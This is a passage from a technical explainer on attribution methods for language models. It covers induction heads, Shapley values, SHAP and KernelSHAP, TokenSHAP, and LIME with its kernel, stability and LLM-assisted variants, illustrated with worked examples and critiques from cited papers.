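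Olsson and colleagues also hypothesized that induction heads are responsible for much of in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start. They measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 500th token and the 50th. Early in training, they found a short period in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved abruptly. Models with one layer, which cannot build the two-step mechanism, showed no abrupt improvement.

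Induction heads form at the same point in training as a jump in in-context learning, but the two might have a common cause. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested whether they were causally linked by altering the keys so that each one also included information from the previous token, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and in larger models it came earlier. In small trained models, ablating induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning, and ablating most other heads had much less effect.

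The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is strongest for small models made only of attention layers, where the researchers could both ablate the heads and read the mechanism from the weights. For larger models with feed-forward blocks, the evidence was mainly that the heads and the ability appeared at the same time in training, and Olsson and colleagues say that another mechanism could have formed in the same period and contributed. Researchers later traced how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence and found induction heads in a supporting role that nobody could have identified from an attention map.

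## How Shapley values divide an output among parts of the prompt

Drawing an attention map requires access to the network's internals. Many people who use a language model can only send it prompts and read the output, so they have to remove parts of a prompt, run the model again and see what changes. In the "not bad" example, the words score −0.2 and −0.8 alone but +0.4 together, which is 1.4 more than the sum of their separate scores. The best-known rule for dividing that 1.4 between the words is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

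### Coalitions and orderings

A coalition game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$, which gives a number $v(S)$ for every subset, or coalition, $S$ of the players. For a language model, the players are parts of the prompt, and $v(S)$ is computed from the model's output when only the parts in $S$ are present. Game theorists usually set the value of the empty coalition, $v(\emptyset)$, to zero. A language model produces an output even for an empty prompt, so here $v(\emptyset)$ is a baseline, and Shapley values divide the difference between $v(N)$ and that baseline among the parts.

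What a player adds to a coalition usually depends on who is already in it. The Shapley value of player $i$ is the average of what $i$ adds over all the orders in which the players could join:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is one ordering and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who join before $i$ in it. Many orderings have the same set of players before $i$, and grouping them gives an equivalent formula:

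$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$. With three players, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ contains just one of the other players, and 1/3 when $S$ contains both.

"Not bad" has two players and therefore two orderings. (The order of joining has nothing to do with the order of the words in the text.)

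| Order of joining | "not" adds | "bad" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| "bad", then "not" | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.5 | −0.1 |

The scores sum to +0.4, the model's output for the whole text. Each word's score is the model's output for that word alone plus half of the 1.4.

Deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the score by 0.6, although the word's Shapley value of −0.1 is easily misread as meaning that deletion would raise the score slightly. The Shapley value is negative because it averages the effect of adding "bad" after "not", which is +0.6, with the effect of adding it first, which is −0.8. The second figure comes from running the model on "bad" alone, which is not the text being explained.

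### The axioms

The usual argument for averaging over orderings is that no other rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if we add two value functions together, each player's score is the sum of its scores in the two separate games.

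Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the uniqueness depends on additivity, the least compelling of the four axioms. Without it, one could give null players zero and divide the total equally among everyone else. "Not" and "bad" would then get +0.2 each, and the other three axioms would still hold. Kumar and colleagues think that the sum of two games has little meaning in explaining a model. This seems too harsh for language models, because additivity guarantees that a word's score for a logit difference equals its score for the first logit minus its score for the second, which is useful when comparing two candidate answers.

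Their other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a model multiplies its inputs together, and the inputs are independent with an average of zero. The expected output stays at zero until every input is known, so Shapley values give each input an equal share of the output, regardless of the input's size. For example, if the inputs are 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each input gets a third of it.

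Words that affect the output only in combination can get the same Shapley values as words that act independently. If "Eiffel", "Tower" and "in" raise the logit of "Paris" by 6, but only when all three are present, each word gets a score of 2. Each would also get 2 if every word raised the logit by 2 independently of the others. However, deleting one word would lower the logit by 6 in the first case and by 2 in the second.

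### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several explanation methods together under the name SHAP. They treat an explanation as a small model in its own right:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

Each $z'_i$ is 1 if part $i$ of the input is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_i$ is that part's score. LIME also produces explanations of this form. Lundberg and Lee set three requirements. Local accuracy requires $g$ to equal the real model's output when every part is present. Missingness requires a score of zero for anything absent from the original input. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a part's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, that part's score does not fall. For a given value function, only the Shapley values meet all three requirements.

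The proof does not specify the value function, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider this often the most consequential choice in the procedure. Lundberg and Lee chose the model's expected output given only the features in $S$, so the baseline $\phi_0$ is the average output over the data. If a bank's model gives applicants an average default risk of 10% and this applicant 25%, the scores divide the 15-point difference among the applicant's features. They explain why the prediction differs from the average, although Kumar and colleagues observe that there may be no applicant with the average risk.

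These expected outputs are hard to compute. Lundberg and Lee approximated them by filling in the missing features independently of the known ones, a shortcut that later caused a long dispute. They also introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates all the scores together by weighted regression.

### Choices for a language model

A bank's model has the same columns for every applicant and a population of applicants to average over. Prompts have neither, so an analyst who wants Shapley values for a language model has to make several choices that tabular data would already determine.

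One choice is what counts as a player. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses tokens or longer pieces of the prompt. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives a model a list of a patient's symptoms and makes each symptom a player. For a system that answers questions from five retrieved documents, the documents are a sensible choice, because a prompt with three documents is about as natural as one with five. Grouping parts of the prompt also affects the scores of parts outside the group. If "Eiffel Tower" is a single player in the example above, it gets 3 and the score for "in" rises from 2 to 3, though the model and the prompt are the same.

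The analyst also has to decide what replaces an absent part. Deleting it is simple but leaves texts such as "The Tower in", and a neutral marker in the gap may be just as strange to the model. Another option is to fill the gap with other words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) does this, though without Shapley values. Its method treats every token in the vocabulary as a possible replacement and weights each one by how probable the model finds it given the prompt text on both sides of the gap. A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the original response's probability with the token in place and its weighted average probability over the replacements.

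Such replacements keep the text natural, but if the context makes a token easy to guess, the model mostly puts the same token back. The score is then close to zero even if the model relies on that token. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight small models, with between 137 million and about 1.7 billion parameters, and found that tokens with scores near zero were mostly ones the context had nearly determined. A low score in this method can therefore mean that the token was redundant rather than that the model ignored it.

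Finally, $v(S)$ has to be a number, but a language model's answer is text. For a choice between two tokens, the logit difference is the obvious candidate. Using probabilities instead can create interactions that the logits don't have. Suppose only two answers are possible, the logit difference starts at 0, and each of two words adds 2 to it. The probability of the favoured answer rises from 50% to 88% with one word and to 98% with both. The second word adds 10 points and the first adds 38, only because the effect is measured in probability.

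For a longer answer, the analyst can use the log probability of the whole response, which is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. This sum weights every token equally, so a word in the prompt may score highly because it affects the phrasing rather than the fact she cares about.

Another approach is to have the model write a new answer for each coalition and measure how similar it is to the original. Horovicz and Goldshmidt compare word counts, giving rarer words more weight (TF-IDF). By that measure, "the drug is safe for children" and "the drug is not safe for children" are similar, so a word in the prompt that reversed the advice could get a lower score than one that only changed the wording. Naudot and colleagues use a separate sentence model to compare embeddings of the answers, which should handle paraphrases better. Both methods measure how much a part of the prompt helps keep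 the answer the same, but not what the model would otherwise have answered.

### Too many coalitions

A prompt with $n$ players has $2^n$ coalitions, and each one requires its own run of the model. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026), which divides a server's energy use among the requests it handles together, gives the number of runs as 255 for 8 players and about 4.3 billion for 32. If each token is a player, a short paragraph has more than 32 players.

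Analysts usually estimate Shapley values by sampling random orderings of the parts of the prompt. For each ordering, they add the parts one at a time and record how much each one changes the output, then average each part's changes across the orderings. With 50 tokens and 200 orderings, this takes about 10,000 model runs, while an exact calculation takes more than $10^{15}$. The estimates are right on average, and halving their typical error takes four times as many orderings.

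Horovicz and Goldshmidt's TokenSHAP removes each token from the prompt in turn, then tests a random selection of other token combinations. The model answers each shortened prompt, and each answer is compared with the answer to the full prompt. A token's score is the average similarity for prompts that contain it, minus the average for prompts that don't.

Despite its name, this method does not compute the Shapley value, because it gives every combination equal weight. The Shapley formula weights combinations by how many orderings lead to them. The weights agree when there are two players, but in the "Eiffel Tower" example equal weighting would give the three words 1.5 each, for a total of 4.5 instead of 6. Horovicz and Goldshmidt rescale the scores, so they are meaningful only relative to one another. Without extra random combinations, the method ranks tokens by how much the answer changes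 when each one is deleted.

The TokenSHAP paper tests its method by inserting random words into prompts from the Alpaca dataset and checking whether they get lower scores than the real words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should produce no gap on average, so the 0.017 suggests that chance alone can produce differences about half as large as TokenSHAP's. The test also assumes that the inserted words don't affect the answer. If one did, a faithful method would have to give it a high score.

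They also compared sampled scores with scores from the full set of combinations. The sampled scores were more accurate than scores from single deletions alone only when the sample covered about 40% of all combinations. For a prompt of 20 tokens, that is more than 400,000 runs, so in practice most of the information will come from the single deletions.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by using a different game, whose Shapley values can be computed exactly. It explains one token of a model's answer at a time, and the players are the tokens of the source text the model used to answer the question. For each source token, the method stores a vector representing the words that lead up to it. It then finds the stored vectors closest to the one for the answer so far, and the source tokens paired with those vectors vote on the next token. The value function is 1 if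 the vote picks the token in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Computing the exact Shapley values takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the source text's length.

TokenShapley was 11 to 23% more accurate than earlier methods at finding the relevant evidence on two benchmarks. This is useful for checking a date in an answer against the source. But its value function never removes anything from the language model's prompt, so the scores are exact for the voting procedure and only suggestive about the model, which might have produced the date from its training instead of the source.

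### Random answers

Shapley's axioms assume that each coalition has one fixed value, but an application that samples its tokens can answer the same prompt differently each time. Naudot and colleagues worked out what happens when a coalition's value varies.

Efficiency is the axiom that fails if the analyst reruns the model each time she needs a coalition's value and gets different results. When we add up all the players' scores, the value of every coalition except the empty and full ones is added in some places and subtracted in others. These terms cancel when the value stays the same across runs. Suppose she gets −0.2 for "not" alone when computing the score of "not", but −0.4 when computing the score of "bad". The score of "bad" is then 0 instead of −0.1, and the two scores sum to +0.5, although the full text scores +0.4.

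The symmetry and null-player axioms still hold, but only conditionally. If two parts of the prompt produce exactly the same results in every coalition, they get the same score, and a part that never changes any result gets zero. With random answers, these conditions will rarely hold exactly, so an irrelevant word will usually get a small score that is pure noise.

Naudot and colleagues consider two remedies. The analyst can store the first answer for each coalition and reuse it, which restores all three axioms and reduces the number of runs from $n2^n$ to $2^n$, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten symptoms. But the scores then describe one set of random draws and make the model look more predictable than it is. Alternatively, she can run each coalition several times and average the answers. This reduces the noise, but they show that it doesn't restore efficiency if she computes a new average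 each time she needs a coalition's value. Their argument suggests combining the two remedies by averaging several answers for each coalition once, then storing and reusing that average, because the proof of efficiency requires only that every coalition keep a single value.

Sampling makes $v(S)$ random only when the value function depends on newly written text. Often $v(S)$ can instead be a logit difference or the log probability of a fixed response. Computing these involves no sampling, so the value is the same on every run, apart from small numerical variations in some computing setups.

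To run the model fewer times, Naudot and colleagues also tried two shortcuts. Leave-one-out removes one part at a time from the full prompt. A sliding window computes Shapley values within a few neighbouring parts, with everything outside the window left in place, then averages over the windows. With ten symptoms and a window of three, this takes at most 64 different prompts. Neither shortcut satisfies efficiency, and the sliding window can also give different scores to interchangeable parts, because a part's position determines which other parts share its windows.

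Leave-one-out has a more serious weakness when information is redundant. If either a rash or a fever is enough for the model's diagnosis, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. If the diagnosis requires both, leave-one-out credits each with the whole effect. These scores accurately describe the effect of single deletions, but they don't divide the total effect between the two symptoms.

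Naudot and colleagues ran an experiment with gpt-4.1-mini, using prompts of up to ten symptoms. The method that used stored answers agreed most consistently with the standard Shapley calculation, and leave-one-out fluctuated most. Randomness in the model's answers also affected the standard calculation, so part of any disagreement will have come from that noise. The experiment covered only one model, and the paper presents it mainly as an illustration of the theory.

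### Conditional and interventional value functions

The dispute over SHAP concerns what to do about features the coalition leaves out. Write $x_S$ for the known features of the case and $X_{\bar S}$ for the rest, which vary at random. The conditional value function averages over values that are likely given the known ones:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

The interventional (or marginal) value function averages over values drawn without regard to the known ones:

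$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Suppose a model uses waist size to predict mortality, and we know a person's body mass index (BMI) but not their waist size. The conditional version fills in waist sizes from people with a similar BMI. The interventional version fills in waist sizes from the whole population, including some that nobody with this BMI could have. The two versions agree if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but KernelSHAP computes the interventional one because it assumes independence as a shortcut.

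Conditional scores can credit features that the model never uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on the health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left BMI out of the model but still scored it along with the other features. Its interventional score was zero, while its conditional score was nonzero because knowing someone's BMI changes their expected waist circumference, and therefore the expected prediction. The credit given to BMI reduced the scores of the other features.

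Whether this is a fault depends on what the analyst is looking for. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, denying loans by neighbourhood, which can exclude an ethnic group without recording anyone's ethnicity. A conditional score for ethnicity could expose a model that relies on such a proxy, while an interventional score would be zero.

Interventional scores require running the model on unnatural inputs, and its outputs on those inputs can distort the scores. If one column of a table is always the product of two others, sampling that column separately produces rows that break the rule and are unlike anything in the model's training data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes how earlier researchers exploited this by building models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature such as race for realistic inputs but behaved differently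 on other inputs, so that the feature received no credit.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) favours the conditional version because a change in behaviour has no clear meaning if the system is responding to a situation that could not exist. It adds that giving unused features a score of exactly zero matters little in practice, since most learned models use every feature to some degree. This is plausible for transformers, because nearly any change to a prompt shifts the logits slightly.

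Deleting words from a prompt is closer to the interventional version, since the remaining words don't affect what fills the gap. A fragment such as "The Tower in" is possible, unlike a contradictory row of a table, and language models are trained on plenty of broken text. But when the output changes, the analyst cannot tell from the change alone whether the cause was the loss of the word's meaning or the strangeness of the remaining sentence.

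### Adding a redundant feature

Kumar and colleagues regard the choice between the two versions as a catch-22, and they show that the conditional one has a further defect. Take a model with features $A$ and $B$, and add a feature $C$ that always equals $B$. Anyone who knows $B$ also knows $C$, so under the conditional value function $v(B) = v(C) = v(BC)$ and $v(AB) = v(AC) = v(ABC)$. Write $\Delta(A, S)$ for what $A$ adds to coalition $S$. With only $A$ and $B$ as players, the scores are:

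$$\phi(A) = \tfrac12\Delta(A,\emptyset) + \tfrac12\Delta(A,B), \qquad \phi(B) = \tfrac12\Delta(B,\emptyset) + \tfrac12\Delta(B,A)$$

With three players, $A$ joins first in a third of the orderings. In the other two thirds, at least one of the twins is already there, and it makes no difference whether it is one or both. $B$ adds something only if it joins before $C$, which leaves a third of the orderings where it comes first and a sixth where it follows $A$ alone:

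$$\phi(A) = \tfrac13\Delta(A,\emptyset) + \tfrac23\Delta(A,B), \qquad \phi(B) = \phi(C) = \tfrac13\Delta(B,\emptyset) + \tfrac16\Delta(B,A)$$

The score of $A$ has changed, although $C$ brought no new information. The figures for "not bad" show how much this can matter. Let $A$ be "bad", let $B$ be "not", and suppose that software attaches a label to each text that records whether it contains "not". Treat the four scores as the expected outputs when only those parts are known. "Bad" adds −0.8 on its own and +0.6 once "not" is known, so its score becomes:

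$$\tfrac13(-0.8) + \tfrac23(0.6) \approx +0.13$$

Adding the label as a player changes the score of "bad" from −0.1 to +0.13, which is also what the other two players get. Kumar and colleagues worry that two auditors of the same model could report different numbers because they disagree about whether to list a sensitive feature's perfect proxy as a separate feature.

They derived this for the conditional version, but the same equations apply to deletion whenever either of two parts is enough on its own. Prompts often contain repetition. A name may appear three times, or an instruction may appear at both the start and the end. If one mention has the same effect as two, counting them as separate players changes the scores of all the other parts.

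As a remedy, Frye and others propose no longer treating all orderings alike. If the analyst knows that $B$ causes $C$, she considers only orderings in which $B$ joins before $C$. Then $C$ gets nothing, and $B$ gets all the credit that the two had shared. Whether $C$ still affects the other scores depends on how the analyst weights the remaining orderings. Kumar and colleagues write that it does not, but if $ABC$, $BAC$ and $BCA$ count equally, $A$ still joins first in only one of the three and keeps its three-player score. Kumar and colleagues also object that the results depend on how much the analyst knows about causes.

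### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, reply that neither version is wrong. They call interventional scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and argue that people have legitimate reasons to want either.

Their example of the former is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a model on LendingClub loans and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score. They then set up to ten of the top features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

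This result was nearly inevitable because a feature's interventional score in a linear model is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is its coefficient, $x_i$ the applicant's value and $\mu_i$ the average. Setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly this amount. The experiment illustrates what the scores mean in a linear model, but gives little reason to expect the same from a neural network, where the effect of one change depends on the others.

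For the other case, Chen and colleagues took the activity levels of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each group of correlated genes. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores. This helps a biologist who wants to know which genes might matter, not which one the model arbitrarily picked from a group. She could get much the same benefit by using interventional scores with a model that spreads weight over correlated genes. That approach took seconds, while setting up the conditional calculation took six hours.

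The reply seems right about which version to use for most questions about language models. Someone who asks why a model refused a request wants to know about that model, and giving credit to a phrase that didn't affect the model's output would mislead her. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used SHAP implementations use the interventional version by default. The reply is a weaker answer to the complaint about unnatural inputs, because a score can be true to the model and still mostly reflect how the model behaves on texts that nobody would send it.

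People who read the scores may not notice when they are based on unrealistic inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found one variant clearer than the others they saw. That variant produces the least realistic inputs, because it draws a value for each absent feature independently of all the other features, including the other absent ones.

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise that intervenes on features, as the interventional version does, but averages only over inputs that a separate model classifies as realistic. This protects the scores against models built to behave differently on unrealistic inputs. But when two features are closely correlated, only some combinations of their values are realistic, so one that the model ignores may again get credit. To apply this method to prompts, an analyst would need a classifier that can tell which shortened texts are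 natural enough to include, and the scores would depend on its threshold.

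## How LIME approximates a model near one prompt

A Shapley value draws on shortened versions of a prompt at every length, down to the empty text, whereas LIME approximates the model near one prompt. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a year before SHAP. They reasoned that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole, but that its behaviour on texts close to one particular text may be simple enough for a weighted sum of words to imitate. The weighted sum is called a local surrogate, and its coefficients are the attribution scores the user sees. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited the original by January 2025.

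### The algorithm for text

To explain a model's output on a text with $d$ distinct words, the standard software goes through these steps:

1. Choose a random number of words, between 1 and $d$, and delete every occurrence of them. Repeat this to get 5,000 shortened texts by default.
2. Run the model on each text and record a number, usually the probability of one class.
3. Weight each text by how close it is to the original.
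4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded numbers from which words are present.
5. Show the user the largest coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the objective as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the original text, $z$ a shortened text, and $z'$ a list of ones and zeros that records which words $z$ still has. The surrogate is $g$, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight from step 3, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise, which keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the solution by selecting $K$ words with Lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fitting the coefficients of those words by least squares.

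LIME is especially useful for exposing a classifier's reliance on irrelevant words, as an example in the LIME paper shows. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages kept out of training. LIME's top words for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. Anyone can confirm such a finding by deleting the word and running the classifier again.

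LIME's coefficients are also sensible for models simple enough to check by hand. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that a word's coefficient is approximately its actual contribution in a linear model, and that the words that decide a small decision tree's prediction get large coefficients. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, proved a similar result for a classifier with a single attention layer. A token's coefficient depends on its attention weight multiplied by its value vector's effect on the output, minus the same product for the marker that replaces deleted words. The coefficient therefore reflects the value vectors, which an attention map leaves out. These proofs don't extend to models with many layers.

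### Kernel width

The weighting function $\pi_x$ is called the kernel. In the text software it depends only on the share $t$ of distinct words that a shortened text has lost:

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The kernel width $\nu$ determines which texts count as close to the prompt. At the default of 0.25, a text that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. With a width of 0.1, the text that has lost half its words gets only 0.01. With a width of 1, it gets 0.96, and nearly all texts get substantial weight.

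LIME's default width makes the approximation less local than the method's name suggests. Step 1 makes heavy deletions as common as light ones, so for a long text about four fifths of the total weight goes to versions with more than a tenth of the words deleted. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

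The "not bad" example shows how a sign can flip. We can fit a surrogate to its four texts twice, once with equal weights and once with weights of 1 for the full phrase, 0.5 for each single word and 0.1 for the empty text.

| Text | Model's score | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, local weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | −0.35 | −0.93 |
| not | −0.2 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| bad | −0.8 | −0.45 | −0.61 |
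| not bad | +0.4 | +0.05 | +0.31 |

With equal weights, the coefficients are +0.5 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad", and the surrogate is wrong by 0.35 on every text. Local weights change the coefficients to +0.92 and +0.32. This brings the surrogate within 0.1 of the model on the full phrase, but its error on the empty text rises to 0.93. The sign of the coefficient for "bad" therefore depends on how much weight the analyst gives to texts other than the review itself.

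If we give the empty text no weight, the coefficients become +1.2 and +0.6, which are the effects of deleting each word separately from the full phrase. As the kernel narrows, LIME's coefficients approach these single-deletion effects, which an analyst could measure directly with one run per word instead of 5,000 runs in total.

### The kernel that returns Shapley values

Equal weighting gave +0.5 and −0.1, which are also the Shapley values of the two words. With two words this is a coincidence of the small example. Lundberg and Lee found a kernel that makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values for any number of words, and their KernelSHAP method uses it:

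$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

Here $|z'|$ is the number of words still present. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, because the formula divides by zero there. Sarpong and Commey explain that software handles this by requiring the surrogate to match the model exactly on both texts. For "not bad", the surrogate must therefore give 0 for the empty text, and its two coefficients must add up to 0.4. The single words score −0.2 and −0.8, which add up to −1.0. Adding 0.7 to each gives the closest pair with the right total, +0.5 and −0.1.

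With three words, the two weightings give different results. In the "Eiffel Tower" example, equal weights give each word 1.5 and the Shapley kernel gives each word 2. More generally, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes how different kernels produce different known ways of dividing a total among players, and only a carefully chosen one produces Shapley values.

KernelSHAP uses the Shapley kernel, which is not local, meaning that its weights do not consistently fall as more words are removed from the prompt. For a ten-word prompt, it gives a weight of 0.1 both to a text missing one word and to a text with only one word left. LIME's default kernel gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02. The two methods therefore fit the same kind of surrogate for different purposes, and there is no reason to expect their scores to agree on a prompt whose words interact.

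The regression is also an efficient way to estimate Shapley values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that it gave much more accurate estimates than sampling random orderings of the features, both for a dense decision tree with ten features and for one that used only 3 of 100 features.

### What a linear fit leaves out

A linear surrogate with one coefficient for "not" and one for "bad" cannot represent how "not" reverses "bad", whatever kernel is used. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled texts and showing the user the result.

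That check is useful, but an analyst can't use it to choose the width. For "not bad", the fit improves only because fewer texts count. The surrogate with equal weights accounts for about 35% of the variation in the model's scores, and the one with local weights accounts for about 74% of the weighted variation. The one that ignores the empty text fits perfectly, since three coefficients (including the starting value) can match any three scores, but it predicts −1.4 for the empty text, where the model gives 0.

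A surrogate based on words also cannot represent some kinds of dependence. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so ten occurrences of "good" in a review share one coefficient, even if one of them follows "not".

### Variation between runs

Two runs of LIME on the same text sample different deletions and so fit different surrogates. *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies this random sampling as the major source of LIME's instability. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows, but the number their proof requires grows with the ninth power of $d$ and includes a factor that exceeds $10^{69}$ at the default width. Their proof therefore gives no useful guarantee for 5,000 samples.

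*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) used LIME to explain predictions by BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, with between 1,000 and 7,000 samples. On IMDB film reviews, it found that with fewer than 4,000 samples, slight changes in the number of samples produced significantly dissimilar explanations. LIME's default number of samples is only a little above 4,000. A prompt with ten parts has just 1,024 shortened versions, so the analyst can easily avoid the problem by running them all.

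It is hard to say how much LIME's scores should change when someone rewords the text, and the measured change depends heavily on how the word rankings are compared. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, searched for small rewordings that left a DistilBERT classifier's prediction the same but changed LIME's ranking of the words. They made 50 attempts for each combination of settings and counted an attempt as successful if the similarity between the old and new rankings fell to a set threshold. On descriptions of medical symptoms, with a threshold of 50%, the success rate ranged from 100% with a measure that compares the rankings position by position to 2% with one that compares the sets of words and weights them by their coefficients. A measure that gives most weight to the top few words produced a rate of 24%.

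One of their examples suggests why. They changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's complaint about heartburn. LIME still ranked "heartburn" first, with its coefficient rising from 1.77 to 2.16, but "choking" moved from fourth place to second and "eat" from second to fourth. The similarity of the two explanations was 0.10 on the measure that compares them position by position and 0.75 on the one that favours the top of the list. Both explanations would have given a doctor the same main reason for the prediction. Burger and colleagues attribute the near-certain success under the strictest measure to LIME's own sampling variation, not to the rewording.

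Other cases look worse. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, replaced "play" with "toy" in a sentence about playing tennis near a dog. The score for "tennis" rose from 0.04, near the bottom of the list, to 3.04, at the top, and the similarity of the rankings fell to 28.9%. The altered phrase, "while i toy tennis", is hardly English, and the classifier may have relied more on "tennis" in that sentence. If it did, the explanation should have changed. These experiments also search for the most damaging change, so they show what an attacker could find, not how much scores vary in ordinary use.

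Researchers can make LIME repeatable without making it accurate. *OptiLIME* describes a variant that uses training examples instead of random samples. This variant gives the same answer each time but may approximate the model badly where training examples are scarce. Narrowing the kernel makes LIME less repeatable because fewer of the sampled texts carry much weight, so the analyst needs more runs to get a steady result.

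### Broken text and helper models

Deleting random words leaves fragments such as "movie bad", so the surrogate is fitted to the classifier's behaviour on text that may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces deletion with rewriting. The method chooses which words to keep, and a helper language model fills the gaps to produce fluent text. Each explanation uses 20 of these texts, half meant to preserve the classifier's prediction and half meant to change it. The method then fits a linear surrogate, weighting each text by the words it shares with the original and by how similar it is in meaning.

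Mihaila and colleagues tested this on 150 short texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly. They compared the scores with human annotators' judgments of which words were important. The figures below are the probability that a word marked as important scores higher than an unmarked one, so chance is 0.5. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that needs access to the network's gradients, is included for comparison.

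| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (a version that groups words) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| LIME-LLM with GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| LIME-LLM with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |

The paper's headline gain, up to 135% over LIME, comes from the last column, where LIME scored 0.255, far below chance. Mihaila and colleagues attribute this to broken sentences carrying no signal about grammar. But scores without signal would be near 0.5, so 0.255 suggests that something in the comparison systematically pushed the marked words down the ranking. SHAP, which also deletes words, stayed above 0.5 throughout. The gains with Claude over SHAP are much smaller, between 0.05 and 0.15.

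Agreement with human annotators measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and the method may favour plausible answers by design. When the helper is asked to change the prediction, the software preferentially removes words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words. A word that doesn't affect the classifier's output should still not score highly, but the method gathers less evidence about words that nobody would expect to matter, such as "Posting". And if the helper is asked to preserve the prediction and replaces "terrible" with "awful", the surrogate will be fitted to an example in which removing "terrible" made no difference.

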